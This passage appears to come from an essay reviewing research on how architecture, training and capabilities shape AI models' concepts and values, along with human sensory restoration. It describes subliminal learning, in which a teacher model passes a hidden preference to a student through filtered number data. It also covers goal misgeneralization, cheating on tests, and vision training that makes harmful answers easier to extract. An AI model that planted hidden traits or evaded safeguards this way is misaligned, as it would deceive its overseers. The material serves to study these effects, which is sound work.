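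*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion confuses the scale of a measure with whether it depends on exact distances. Nearest-neighbour measures are local, but they also ignore exact distances, whereas the overall measures depend on them. The paper therefore takes the shortest tree that joins all the items and compares only which items it links. More capable models increasingly agreed on these links too. Agreement weakened both locally and overall once the measure also required similar distances.

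A more serious objection is that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, two networks may pick the same neighbour for a car because there is only one other car. In a larger one, an image model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption naming the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 15 million items and kept k at 10. The score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that took the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

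Longer captions helped, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The comparison also depends on how consistently a language model represents different captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that correcting for this changes which language models appear to agree best with image models.

Image and text models thus seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions. This disagreement counts less against Chan's thesis because the two kinds of model learn from different data. Models with the same kind of input agree much more closely. For example, six language models from several families ordered the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But these models are all transformers, so their agreement can't show that a very different design would have produced the same concepts.

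A mismatch between two networks' internal representations also does not prove that they will behave differently. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks' behavior agreed although their representations did not line up.

### Shape and texture in image networks

Research on shape and texture compares designs more directly. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to identify the object by its texture, while people identified it by its shape. In 2020 Katherine Hermann and colleagues traced the networks' bias mainly to training, including how engineers crop and alter the pictures, though many researchers had thought it was built into convolutional networks.

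Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also questioned the original test. Its images had the texture across the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The researchers instead removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares. The table gives accuracy as a share of each network's accuracy on the original pictures.

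| Viewer | Squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (transformer) | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained with images and captions) | 76% | 95% | 98% |

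A better training recipe raised ResNet-50's score on shuffled pictures by 34 percentage points without changing its design. The ordinary transformer scored only two points higher than the retrained ResNet-50, so training mattered far more than design in this comparison, which is the closest to Chan's.

However, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 scored much lower than the retrained ResNet-50, so design may matter among convolutional networks. The comparison can't settle this because the networks also differed in size and training. The transformer had more than three times as many adjustable weights as ResNet-50. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) similarly avoids comparing its convolutional networks with its transformers, because only the transformers had trained on blended images.

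The features a network relied on also depended on the subject of the images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch with one basic recipe, it relied most on shape in everyday photographs. It relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

All this evidence is about concepts. A network that labels photographs uses shape or texture to recognize things, but it doesn't pursue either. To learn about values, researchers need agents that can approach one object instead of another.

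### Agents that must choose between colour and shape

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. The researchers then put the agent in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, as if it had come to value yellow things.

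Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in smaller mazes with more than 1,000 agents. In each experiment they kept the network design and training procedure the same and varied only the random seed, a number that determined the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When offered the gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

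How a computer encodes colour largely explains this. Images have separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. When choosing between a red line and a green line on a plain black background, the agents split about evenly. Their choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So an apparent preference for shape was often a preference for whatever appeared in a particular colour channel.

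These agents had the same design, reward and training task, and most were equally good at reaching goals, yet they came to prefer different things. If starting weights count as architecture, this looks like an exception to screening off. But the seed changed the mazes as well as the weights, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the difference. The agents' capabilities may also have differed. An agent that relies on the red channel may barely detect a green line, and so go to the gem because it can't see the alternative. If we counted what each agent can detect among its capabilities, they might then predict its choice without reference to its starting weights.

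Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined the effect of training in more detail. Their agents learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then had a second stage of training with a different goal. After training, each agent chose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, with 100 trials per pair. Its choices were consistent enough that a single ranking of the objects predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

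In this experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive bias of convolutional networks. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek had also used convolutional networks, with the same training algorithm, and their agents mostly followed colour, so the design alone doesn't determine the preference. Image resolution might explain part of the difference, since Brown and Young's agents saw images with four times as many pixels.

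Values from the first stage often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the agent's final preferences considerably, the kind of path dependence shard theorists expect. Across all the agents, however, order accounted for a fairly small part of the variation, and a statistical model that ignored it predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it.

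Brown and Young's own model also suggests how to look for an effect of design. It assigns each feature a salience, which determines how quickly the agent comes to value it. In the simplest version, an agent starts with no preferences and trains on one goal. The value of another object, as a fraction of the goal's value, is then

(sum of squared saliences of the features it shares with the goal) ÷ (sum of squared saliences of all the goal's features)

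Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, and the agent trains on a red cross. The squared saliences sum to 4 + 1 = 5, so a blue cross, which shares only the shape, gets 4/5 of the red cross's value, and a red ring, which shares only the colour, gets 1/5. With the saliences reversed, the red ring would get 4/5. Researchers could train transformers and convolutional networks on the same mazes and estimate the saliences for each. If the estimates differed between agents that could see and reach the objects equally well, design would have an influence of its own.

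All the agents within each maze study had the same design, so neither study shows how much design affects an agent's preferences. Together, the studies do show that changing only the random seed can reverse a preference, and that an agent's preferences follow fairly predictably from its training goals.

### Subliminal learning

The best evidence on starting weights comes from language models. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

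1. The researchers take a language model, the teacher, and instruct it to be obsessed with cats, for instance.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They remove anything from its answers that refers explicitly to the trait, leaving only numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, to produce the same numbers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

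The student's answer is often the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A base model is one that developers have trained on a large body of general text and can then adapt to particular uses.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Instructing or training the teacher to love cats slightly changes how it produces everything, including numbers. If a student starts from the same weights as the teacher, then under certain conditions each step that brings its numbers closer to the teacher's also moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change, so the student picks up the preference too. In a student that starts from different weights, the same adjustment to the numbers need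 not affect its preference for cats.

Suppose two student models can both continue number sequences and talk about cats. They train on the same data and are rewarded for predicting the teacher's next number, but only one comes to prefer cats. If starting weights count as architecture, then capabilities don't screen off architecture here, because knowing the architecture helps us predict the preference even though the students' relevant capabilities, reinforcement signals and new experiences are the same. Saying that only one student has the "ability" to learn about cats from numbers would save the screening-off claim only by making it true by definition.

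Later experiments mostly confirm that sharing a base model matters, but their results differ on whether any preference transfers without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student based on Llama, a model from Meta, never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training and did so in only a few percent of answers afterward. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

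The effect also extends to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

### Starting weights, earlier data or design?

Two base models usually differ in their starting weights, their training text and the order of that text, and they may also differ in design. To separate the effects of these differences, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that share some of these properties but not others. They trained many student models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal, and trained control students on numbers from teachers without one. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for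 its teacher's favourite animal than every control had, and the typical size of the increase when it did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
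| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference passed from teacher to student under every condition, so the two don't need to share starting weights. But sharing them helped a great deal in the Pythia models, where pairs with the same starting weights and differently ordered text passed on much more of the preference than pairs with different weights and the same order. Changing the order alone still reduced the median increase from 35.3 points to 6.0, so earlier training matters too. Among OLMo models, sharing starting weights helped no more than having learned from the same body of text.

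Transfer between Pythia and OLMo was about as weak as between Pythia models with different weights and differently ordered text, so the difference in design seems to have reduced it little further. This fits Martin's claim if architecture means only design. The support is weak, though, because transfer between the Pythia models was already so low that it had little room to fall, and because Pythia and OLMo are both transformers.

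The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights.

The pattern was different when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities include those for animal names, so the data are now related to the preference. In one test, with a larger Pythia student and a smaller Pythia teacher, almost nothing passed once the researchers excluded animal names.

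Ordinary text also carries preferences from one model family to another. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Andrew Draganov and colleagues and by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which this happened even after filtering. Text can hint at its writer's preferences in many more ways than numbers can, and models from different families have all learned to interpret text.

This suggests that capabilities are likely to screen off architecture when the training data have a meaning that both models can pick up, because the same fine-tuning can then push their preferences in the same direction. The results depend on the weights if the data carry a preference only through the peculiarities of one model's weights. A person's upbringing is probably more like the first case, since children learn mostly from things that they and other people understand in similar ways.

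### Do the preferences of capable models converge?

If weights and design mattered a great deal in ordinary training, we might expect language models from different companies to have very different preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option, and then calculated how highly each model ranked every outcome.

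The more capable two models were, the more similar their rankings, even when the models came from different families. The rankings were also somewhat related to what models chose in free-form answers, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models picked their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time on such questions.

We would expect this from Martin's claim if the models also had similar training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that they did, because developers train large models on much of the same text. Most of the models were transformers, so the study had little variation in design to test.

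Part of the convergence may come from the measurement. Less capable models contradicted themselves more often, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random inconsistency makes two rankings look less alike even when the underlying preferences are the same. Researchers could estimate how much of the convergence is real by comparing how closely each model's answers match other models' answers with how closely they match its own when it is asked the same questions again.

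### Why cheating rates don't test the claim

Differences in behaviour between capable models don't necessarily refute the claim that capabilities screen off architecture. This holds even if, to use invented numbers, two companies' models are equally capable but one cheats on 1% of the tasks in a test and the other on 51%.

Such a result would suggest that being capable doesn't by itself determine whether a model values doing a task honestly. But Martin's claim is about agents that also share reinforcement signals and an environment, and two companies may well train their models on different data with different rewards. One company might penalize cheating that the other accidentally rewards, which could produce a gap of 50 percentage points even between two networks of identical design. To test whether architecture affects cheating, a company would have to put two designs through the same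 training, check that they were equally capable, and compare how often they cheated.

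## Language models with and without vision

Like a person born blind, a language model trained only on text learns about red only from words. Multimodal models also take in images, so researchers can compare models with and without vision, and sometimes the same model before and after it gained vision. Vision is a capability, so the two kinds of model could value different things without contradicting Martin's claim. Comparing them can still show whether a new capability changes an agent's concepts and values, and whether it matters how developers attach it.

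### How developers add vision

Many developers give a finished language model vision by adding a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images. The language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, and the encoder does the same for each patch of a picture. A small network translates the encoder's lists into the format the language model uses for text, so the model can process a picture much like extra words. The developers then train the combined system, usually on questions about pictures. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) studied three families of models built this way in *A failure of Imagination*. In all three, Qwen, LLaVA and Pixtral, the training also changes the language model's own weights.

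For Llama 3.2, Meta instead added layers to the language model that bring in information from the encoder. Meta says it trained these layers and the encoder but left the language model's weights unchanged to preserve its existing text abilities. According to a comment in the code of one Hugging Face repository, the added layers act only when the model receives an image.

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from text and images together during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Images can influence such models' concepts as they form. Llama 3.2 was given images only after its language model had formed its concepts, and the images can't change how it handles text.

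### Judging colours by their codes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models pairs drawn from 14 colours and asked how similar the colours in each pair were. The models received each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web designers use. All three models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.6, and GPT-4's at 0.89. GPT-4's ratings produced a colour wheel when analysed with the statistical method that Marmor had used on blind students' rankings.

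GPT-4 was the only one of the three models trained on images. But its advantage over the others was about the same for colour (0.15) as for musical pitch (0.16), which can't be learned from pictures. Marjieh and colleagues therefore think that richer training on text explains the improvement.

A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue a colour contains, so a model could compare the codes without any information about how people see colours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They collected ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They correlated the ratings, and also used an algorithm to line up two sets of ratings without colour labels. They then counted how many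 colours the algorithm paired correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

| Compared with people with ordinary colour vision | Correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading codes | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5, reading codes | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Formula based on amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| LAB, another standard colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

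GPT-4 evidently did more than compare codes, since neither formula paired colours correctly nearly as often. GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, usually paired a colour with one close to the correct match. A version of GPT-4 that was given patches of colour did slightly worse than the version given codes, so seeing the colours during the test did not help. It is harder to tell whether the pictures in GPT-4's earlier training helped.

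What text-only models learn about colour may also differ in kind from what people see. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that these models arrange colours similarly, but that the arrangement follows how languages name colours more than how similar the colours look. An arrangement closer to human perception appears in the early and middle layers and then fades. The convergence on shared concepts that the Platonic hypothesis predicts can therefore come from training on similar text rather than from learning how colours look.

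### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of concepts, using 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 qualities. Seven of these qualities, such as how pleasant or how easy to imagine something is, do not involve a particular sense. Six measure how much people experience the thing through each sense, and five measure how much they experience it by moving parts of the body. The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the human raters, then compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of qualities on which they found no clear evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

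| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensory qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives some of the correlations between the OpenAI models' ratings and people's average ratings. Both models were above 0.90 for pleasantness. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how much people experience something through vision, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy something is to imagine. The increase was smaller for actions of the foot and leg, from 0.38 to 0.58.

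Xu and colleagues suspected that training on images had given GPT-4 and Gemini their advantage. If so, the advantage should be largest on the qualities most closely related to vision, and it was. How closely a quality was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

But these models also differ in ways their makers haven't disclosed. GPT-4's ratings for taste matched individual people's about as well as people's ratings matched one another's, while GPT-3.5's were far off. Neither model has tasted anything, and people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision. Better training on text therefore probably explains the improvement on taste, and it may explain part of the other improvements.

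### The same language model before and after

A cleaner test compares a language model with the multimodal model built from it, giving both only text. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) did this with Llama in *Grounded Concreteness*. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of text questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the text-only original. The larger vision model also rated the concreteness of words slightly more like people do, with an average divergence of 9.4, compared with 10.1 for its text-only original.

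Roy and colleagues attribute these gains to vision, but that is hard to reconcile with Meta's description. If the language weights are the same and the new layers do nothing without an image, both models should give the same answers to text-only prompts. The gains may instead come from later training or some difference in the versions tested.

Singh and colleagues compared models whose language weights did change, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral's Pixtral, with their text-only counterparts. The models had to count the rectangles and trapeziums drawn by a short program, which drew them one line at a time in random order. This is easy for someone who sees the drawing, but doing it from the coordinates alone more or less requires picturing the shapes. The multimodal models did well when given the drawing, but when given the program they did no better than the text-only models. Their internal representations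 of the program also contained no more information about the picture than those of the text-only models.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model to represent each program the way it would have represented the drawing, with no reference to the counting task. The model became considerably better at counting from programs, even for drawings more complex than those in its training. So representing programs like drawings could help the model, but ordinary vision training hadn't taught it to do this.

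Words and pictures are partly connected inside these models, though. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), researchers generated images to match a model's representations of words such as "Jupiter". For many concepts, the images were recognizable even when the researchers used the model's first layer. A model can thus link the word to how the planet looks and still fail to use vision when it reasons about text. Comparisons with the human brain also leave unclear how much vision improves concepts. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, with multimodal models ahead in some studies and text-only models ahead in others.

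### Colour metaphors

In *Statistical or embodied?*, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared learning from text with learning from sight by asking painters, other adults with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind adults and ChatGPT about metaphors such as "green with envy". Each group assigned colours to abstract words and interpreted familiar and unfamiliar metaphors, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*.

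Colour-blind people and people with ordinary colour vision chose very similar colours. Stanford (2025) reports that the two groups agreed with each other more than with the model, GPT-3.5. ChatGPT also referred to physical experience less often in its explanations. USC Chan notes that it failed more often on new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and when asked for "the opposite of green".

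Ethan Nadler, one of the researchers, argued that if people learned colour metaphors purely from patterns in language, a language model should do extremely well at them. This is reasonable for an ideal learner, but GPT-3.5 was far from ideal. It correctly paired only 11.8% of Kawakita and colleagues' 93 colours, while GPT-4 paired 91.4%. Colour-blind people are also a poor stand-in for people without sight, because most of them see many colours. Better comparisons would be people born blind and a recent model trained only on text.

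### Have newer models caught up?

Models have caught up on some measures. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* tested four recent models on 695 words that children learn early. The models' ratings closely resembled people's for concreteness and for how easily a person can physically interact with what a word names. A study cited in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* found that training models on a sample of human ratings substantially improves their ratings of sensory and motor qualities. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from how the models used the rating scale, though such training could also teach them something new about the senses.

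Models still differ greatly from people when they have to come up with the content themselves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts. Some theories hold that people understand such concepts partly through their senses, movements and feelings, and the models' answers consistently differed from people's in how they connected the concepts to such experience. By contrast, earlier work cited in the paper found that models could approximate people's ratings of emotional and sensory qualities.

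Similarly, blind people can name the colours of fruits but don't sort fruits by colour. A model may likewise have learned how strongly people associate a word with the body but not use this when it describes the concept. So ratings alone probably make a model's concepts seem more humanlike than they are.

### What blind people have that a language model lacks

The comparison with blind people fails in two important ways. First, a blind child touches, hears, smells and moves, and learns about sight partly by dealing with people who can see. Kelli, who hid an object from her mother in her pocket, had presumably learned from such experience as well as from words. A text-only model has no body and learns only from text. Second, the model reads far more than any person. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a human 20,000 years to read. A model's success therefore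 shows that text contains the necessary information, but not that a person could learn it from language alone. Its failures also don't show what a blind person would miss.

The differences matter even more for values. People born blind get hungry, feel pain and enjoy company, and these built-in responses give them things to care about. A language model's reinforcement signals come from its training. When developers add vision by training a model on questions about pictures, they reward correct answers, and nothing the model sees is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Blind men may come to care about voices because a pleasant voice is rewarding to hear, but a model that learns to identify a sunset has no comparable reason to care about sunsets. According to shard theory, this training should change a model's values little, except where it happens to reward particular choices.

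### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

Models make different choices when a dilemma is presented as a picture. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six multimodal models moral dilemmas in three forms. The first was plain text, and the second was a video-game-style picture with the dilemma's text printed on it. In the third, the model described the picture and copied out the text, then based its choice on what it had written.

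In one set of dilemmas, the models could act to save some people by sacrificing others. When Llama 3.2 90B read the dilemma as text, its probability of acting was about 0.1 if ten people would die to save one, and 0.6 if one would die to save ten. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. LLaVA's probability of acting was about 0.1 when it read the text, but it almost always acted when it saw the picture. Most models' choices changed much less when they worked from their own descriptions of the pictures.

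Yang and colleagues also measured how features of a dilemma affected the models' willingness to act. A negative number in the table means that the feature made the model less willing.

| Model and feature | Text | Own description | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B: acting uses someone's harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini: acting uses someone's harm as a means | no clear effect | −0.02 | +0.15 |
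| LLaVA 34B: acting benefits the model's own character | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

The models' preference for saving people over animals also weakened considerably with pictures. The effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed numbers of lives more consistently across the three forms, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller. But Gemini often refused to answer in the two written forms and almost never refused when it saw the picture.

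*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judge public opinion. It used 224 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether having children is a duty to society. The models chose which of two answers better fitted public opinion in each of 13 countries, and saw the answers either as words or as two nearly identical pictures. Average accuracy was 72.8% with words and 62.6% with pictures. This drop means that at least 10% of the models' answers changed. The true share is probably higher, because some changes would have turned wrong answers into right ones.

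Failure to understand the pictures explains only part of this. On questions where a model correctly matched both pictures to the written answers, accuracy still fell from 72.6% to 64.9%. The drop was under two points for GPT-5.4 mini but about 11 points for Mistral's model. However, the questions were about what people in a country value, so they tested what the models know about values, not what the models pursue.

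Inconsistency between words and pictures also occurs outside moral questions. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave models identical content as text, as an image or as a mixture of the two. The models answered inconsistently even when they read the text in the image correctly. Models whose internal representations of text and images were closer together were more consistent.

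### Altered values or unconnected values?

A change in a model's choices could mean that vision training altered what the model values. Or the model may still have the values it learned from text, but pictures may fail to bring them into play. Two comparisons together would separate these explanations:

| Comparison | If vision training altered the values | If the values are not connected to pictures |
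|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas in words, before and after vision training | Choices differ | Choices stay the same |
| After vision training, the model's own description against the picture | Choices are similar | Choices differ |

Yang and colleagues made only the second comparison. When choices involved numbers of lives, most models chose much the same from their own descriptions as from the original text, but differently from pictures. This suggests that the values are unconnected. The models read the printed text with over 95% accuracy, so they had the relevant facts. The evidence is weaker for choices about using harm as a means, where Llama's own descriptions moved its choices more than a third of the way towards those it made from pictures. Longer, more detailed descriptions may blur a model's judgement even without vision.

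Llama also comes close to providing the first comparison. If Meta's description is complete, Llama 3.2 handles text exactly as it did before it gained vision, so vision training can't have altered the values it applies to text. When it was given pictures, its aversion to using harm as a means nearly vanished but hardly reversed, as we would expect if pictures failed to activate that aversion.

LLaVA is harder to explain this way. A disconnected value should have no effect, but the prospect of personal benefit went from discouraging LLaVA in text to encouraging it in pictures. Its training on images may have added an influence that operates only when there is a picture. Shard theory can accommodate both cases because it holds that each value, or shard, is active only in some situations. A concern for others could therefore guide choices in text but not in pictures.

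Some evidence also suggests that vision training can weaken existing safeguards. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found that harmful answers were easier to extract from language models after the models were trained on images and instructions. But further training of any kind might have done this. To show that vision was responsible, researchers would need a control model trained for just as long on text alone.

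A more direct test could build on Singh and colleagues' method. Researchers could train a model to represent pictures of everyday scenes the same way it represents written descriptions of them, leaving moral dilemmas out of the training data. If the model then made the same choices in dilemmas shown as pictures as in those described in text, its values had been intact and had only lacked a connection to images. If its choices still differed, its earlier training on images had probably given it new preferences.

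Gemini and Llama both read the printed dilemmas accurately, yet Gemini weighed numbers of lives more consistently. This may be because Gemini learned from text and images together while Llama's developers added vision later, but the two models also had different training data and rewards. To test whether architecture matters, a similar experiment could start with two copies of one language model, add vision to one through new layers and to the other by translating images into its text format, and then give both the same further training. If the two versions understood pictures equally well but still made different moral choices about them, architecture would be influencing those choices in a way that their capabilities don't explain.

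## Senses and tools added late

Llama 3.2 gained vision after its language model had formed its concepts. Some people also gain sight or hearing late, after many of their values have formed. If abilities shape values through rewarding experiences, a late ability should usually shape them less than the same ability from birth, because fewer of those experiences will have involved it. But a late sense may never work as well as an early one, so we have to look first at the evidence on what people can do with it.

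### Restored sight

*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* recounts a question William Molyneux asked John Locke more than three centuries ago. If a man born blind could tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gained sight, could he tell them apart just by looking? Surgeons have since restored sight to some people after long blindness, but their vision usually remains far from sharp.

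The best-known case is S.B., who lost his sight at about ten months old and received corneal grafts after fifty years of blindness. Gregory and Wallace studied him after the operation (*Recovery from Early Blindness*, 1963). According to *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, he could recognize colours and simple shapes quite accurately but had great difficulty with faces, everyday objects and depth. M.M., who was blind from age three to 46, had similar problems and still saw poorly seven years after his operation.

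Six months after the operation, S.B. had learned to use his sight well enough to recognize friends from at least fifteen feet away in a pub and to cross roads with some confidence. New sight can also disrupt an existing ability. *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* describes people who had cataracts removed several years after birth and then became worse at judging the spacing of three sounds, although they quickly got better at locating a single sound.

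What S.B. came to care about is harder to establish, because the evidence consists of visits, impressions and his wife's letters. Gregory and Wallace found that mirrors still fascinated him. He would walk round a lamp post and wonder why it looked different and yet the same, and he badly wanted to drive a car. But he had little interest in cinema or television, and some nights he didn't bother to turn on the light. He found the world drab. While blind, he had been proud of what he could do, such as installing a stove in his shed, but after the operation those achievements seemed paltry. Gregory and Wallace felt that he had lost more than he had gained. He died in August 1960, less than two years after gaining his sight.

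Shard theory can explain part of this. Gardening, making things and going to the pub had rewarded S.B. during his decades without sight, but films never had. His unhappiness needs a different explanation. He seems to have wanted respect both before and after the operation, but gaining sight changed what he had to do to earn it, so this value may have made him miserable because it stayed the same. His workmates' teasing about his inability to read and his painful shingles also contributed, and his wife partly blamed cruelty that both of them had suffered years earlier.

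Some earlier patients also regretted gaining sight. Gregory and Wallace quote a report from 1777 of a young woman who told her father that if her unease continued, she would rather be blind again. Another early report describes patients who avoided company after surgery, though they had hated being alone while blind. But regret may not be typical. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* contrasts these accounts with a more recent study by Kalia and colleagues, in which almost all participants said their lives had improved. They had been blind for five to 22 years, much less than S.B. Their satisfaction and his disappointment are not direct evidence of whether sight gave anyone new values.

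### Hearing through an implant

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals that stimulate the auditory nerve. As with sign language, children benefit from getting access early. *Audiovisual spoken word training can promote or impede auditory-only perceptual learning* cites research in which each year of delay in very early childhood was associated with slower language development. *Cochlear implantation outcomes in adults* reports that adults deaf from birth or early childhood gain less from an implant than adults who lost their hearing later. The same device therefore gives people different abilities depending on what they could hear before.

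Cochlear implants can still help people who receive them as adults. *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* followed 34 people who had been deaf since before they learned to speak and who received implants at an average age of 32. A year later, 15 understood at least half of the words they heard in quiet conditions, while the other 19 understood 40% or fewer. Before surgery, the two groups had differed in how well they spoke and how much speech they understood with hearing aids. Both groups reported better communication after the implant, but quality of life improved only in the group that understood more words.

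*Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation*, however, notes that people deaf from early life are often very satisfied with a late implant even when it barely improves their hearing. But being satisfied with an implant is different from coming to value sound. Someone may be glad to notice traffic or talk more easily with relatives because they already cared about safety and family.

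### Images through touch and sound

Sensory substitution devices use a working sense to deliver information that a missing one would normally provide. In the late 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita seated blind volunteers in a dental chair with 400 movable tips in its back, which pressed a camera's picture into their skin. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* reports that people learned to distinguish horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines this way, and that more advanced users could recognize simple objects and even faces. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* describes the vOICe, a later device that turns images into sound.

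Training can produce something like the experience of seeing. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training*, 18 blind people practised with a tactile device for three months and got better at identifying shapes. Seven of them reported flashes of light that matched the touches, and touch activated the visual cortex only in those seven.

Bach-y-Rita found that experienced users were nonetheless disappointed, because the images carried no feeling. Erotic photographs did not arouse them, and they found it unpleasant to perceive the face of a wife or girlfriend because it conveyed no emotion. These are anecdotes about a few people, but they are unusually relevant to the question of values because the users had gained the ability to recognize a face without gaining any pleasure from it.

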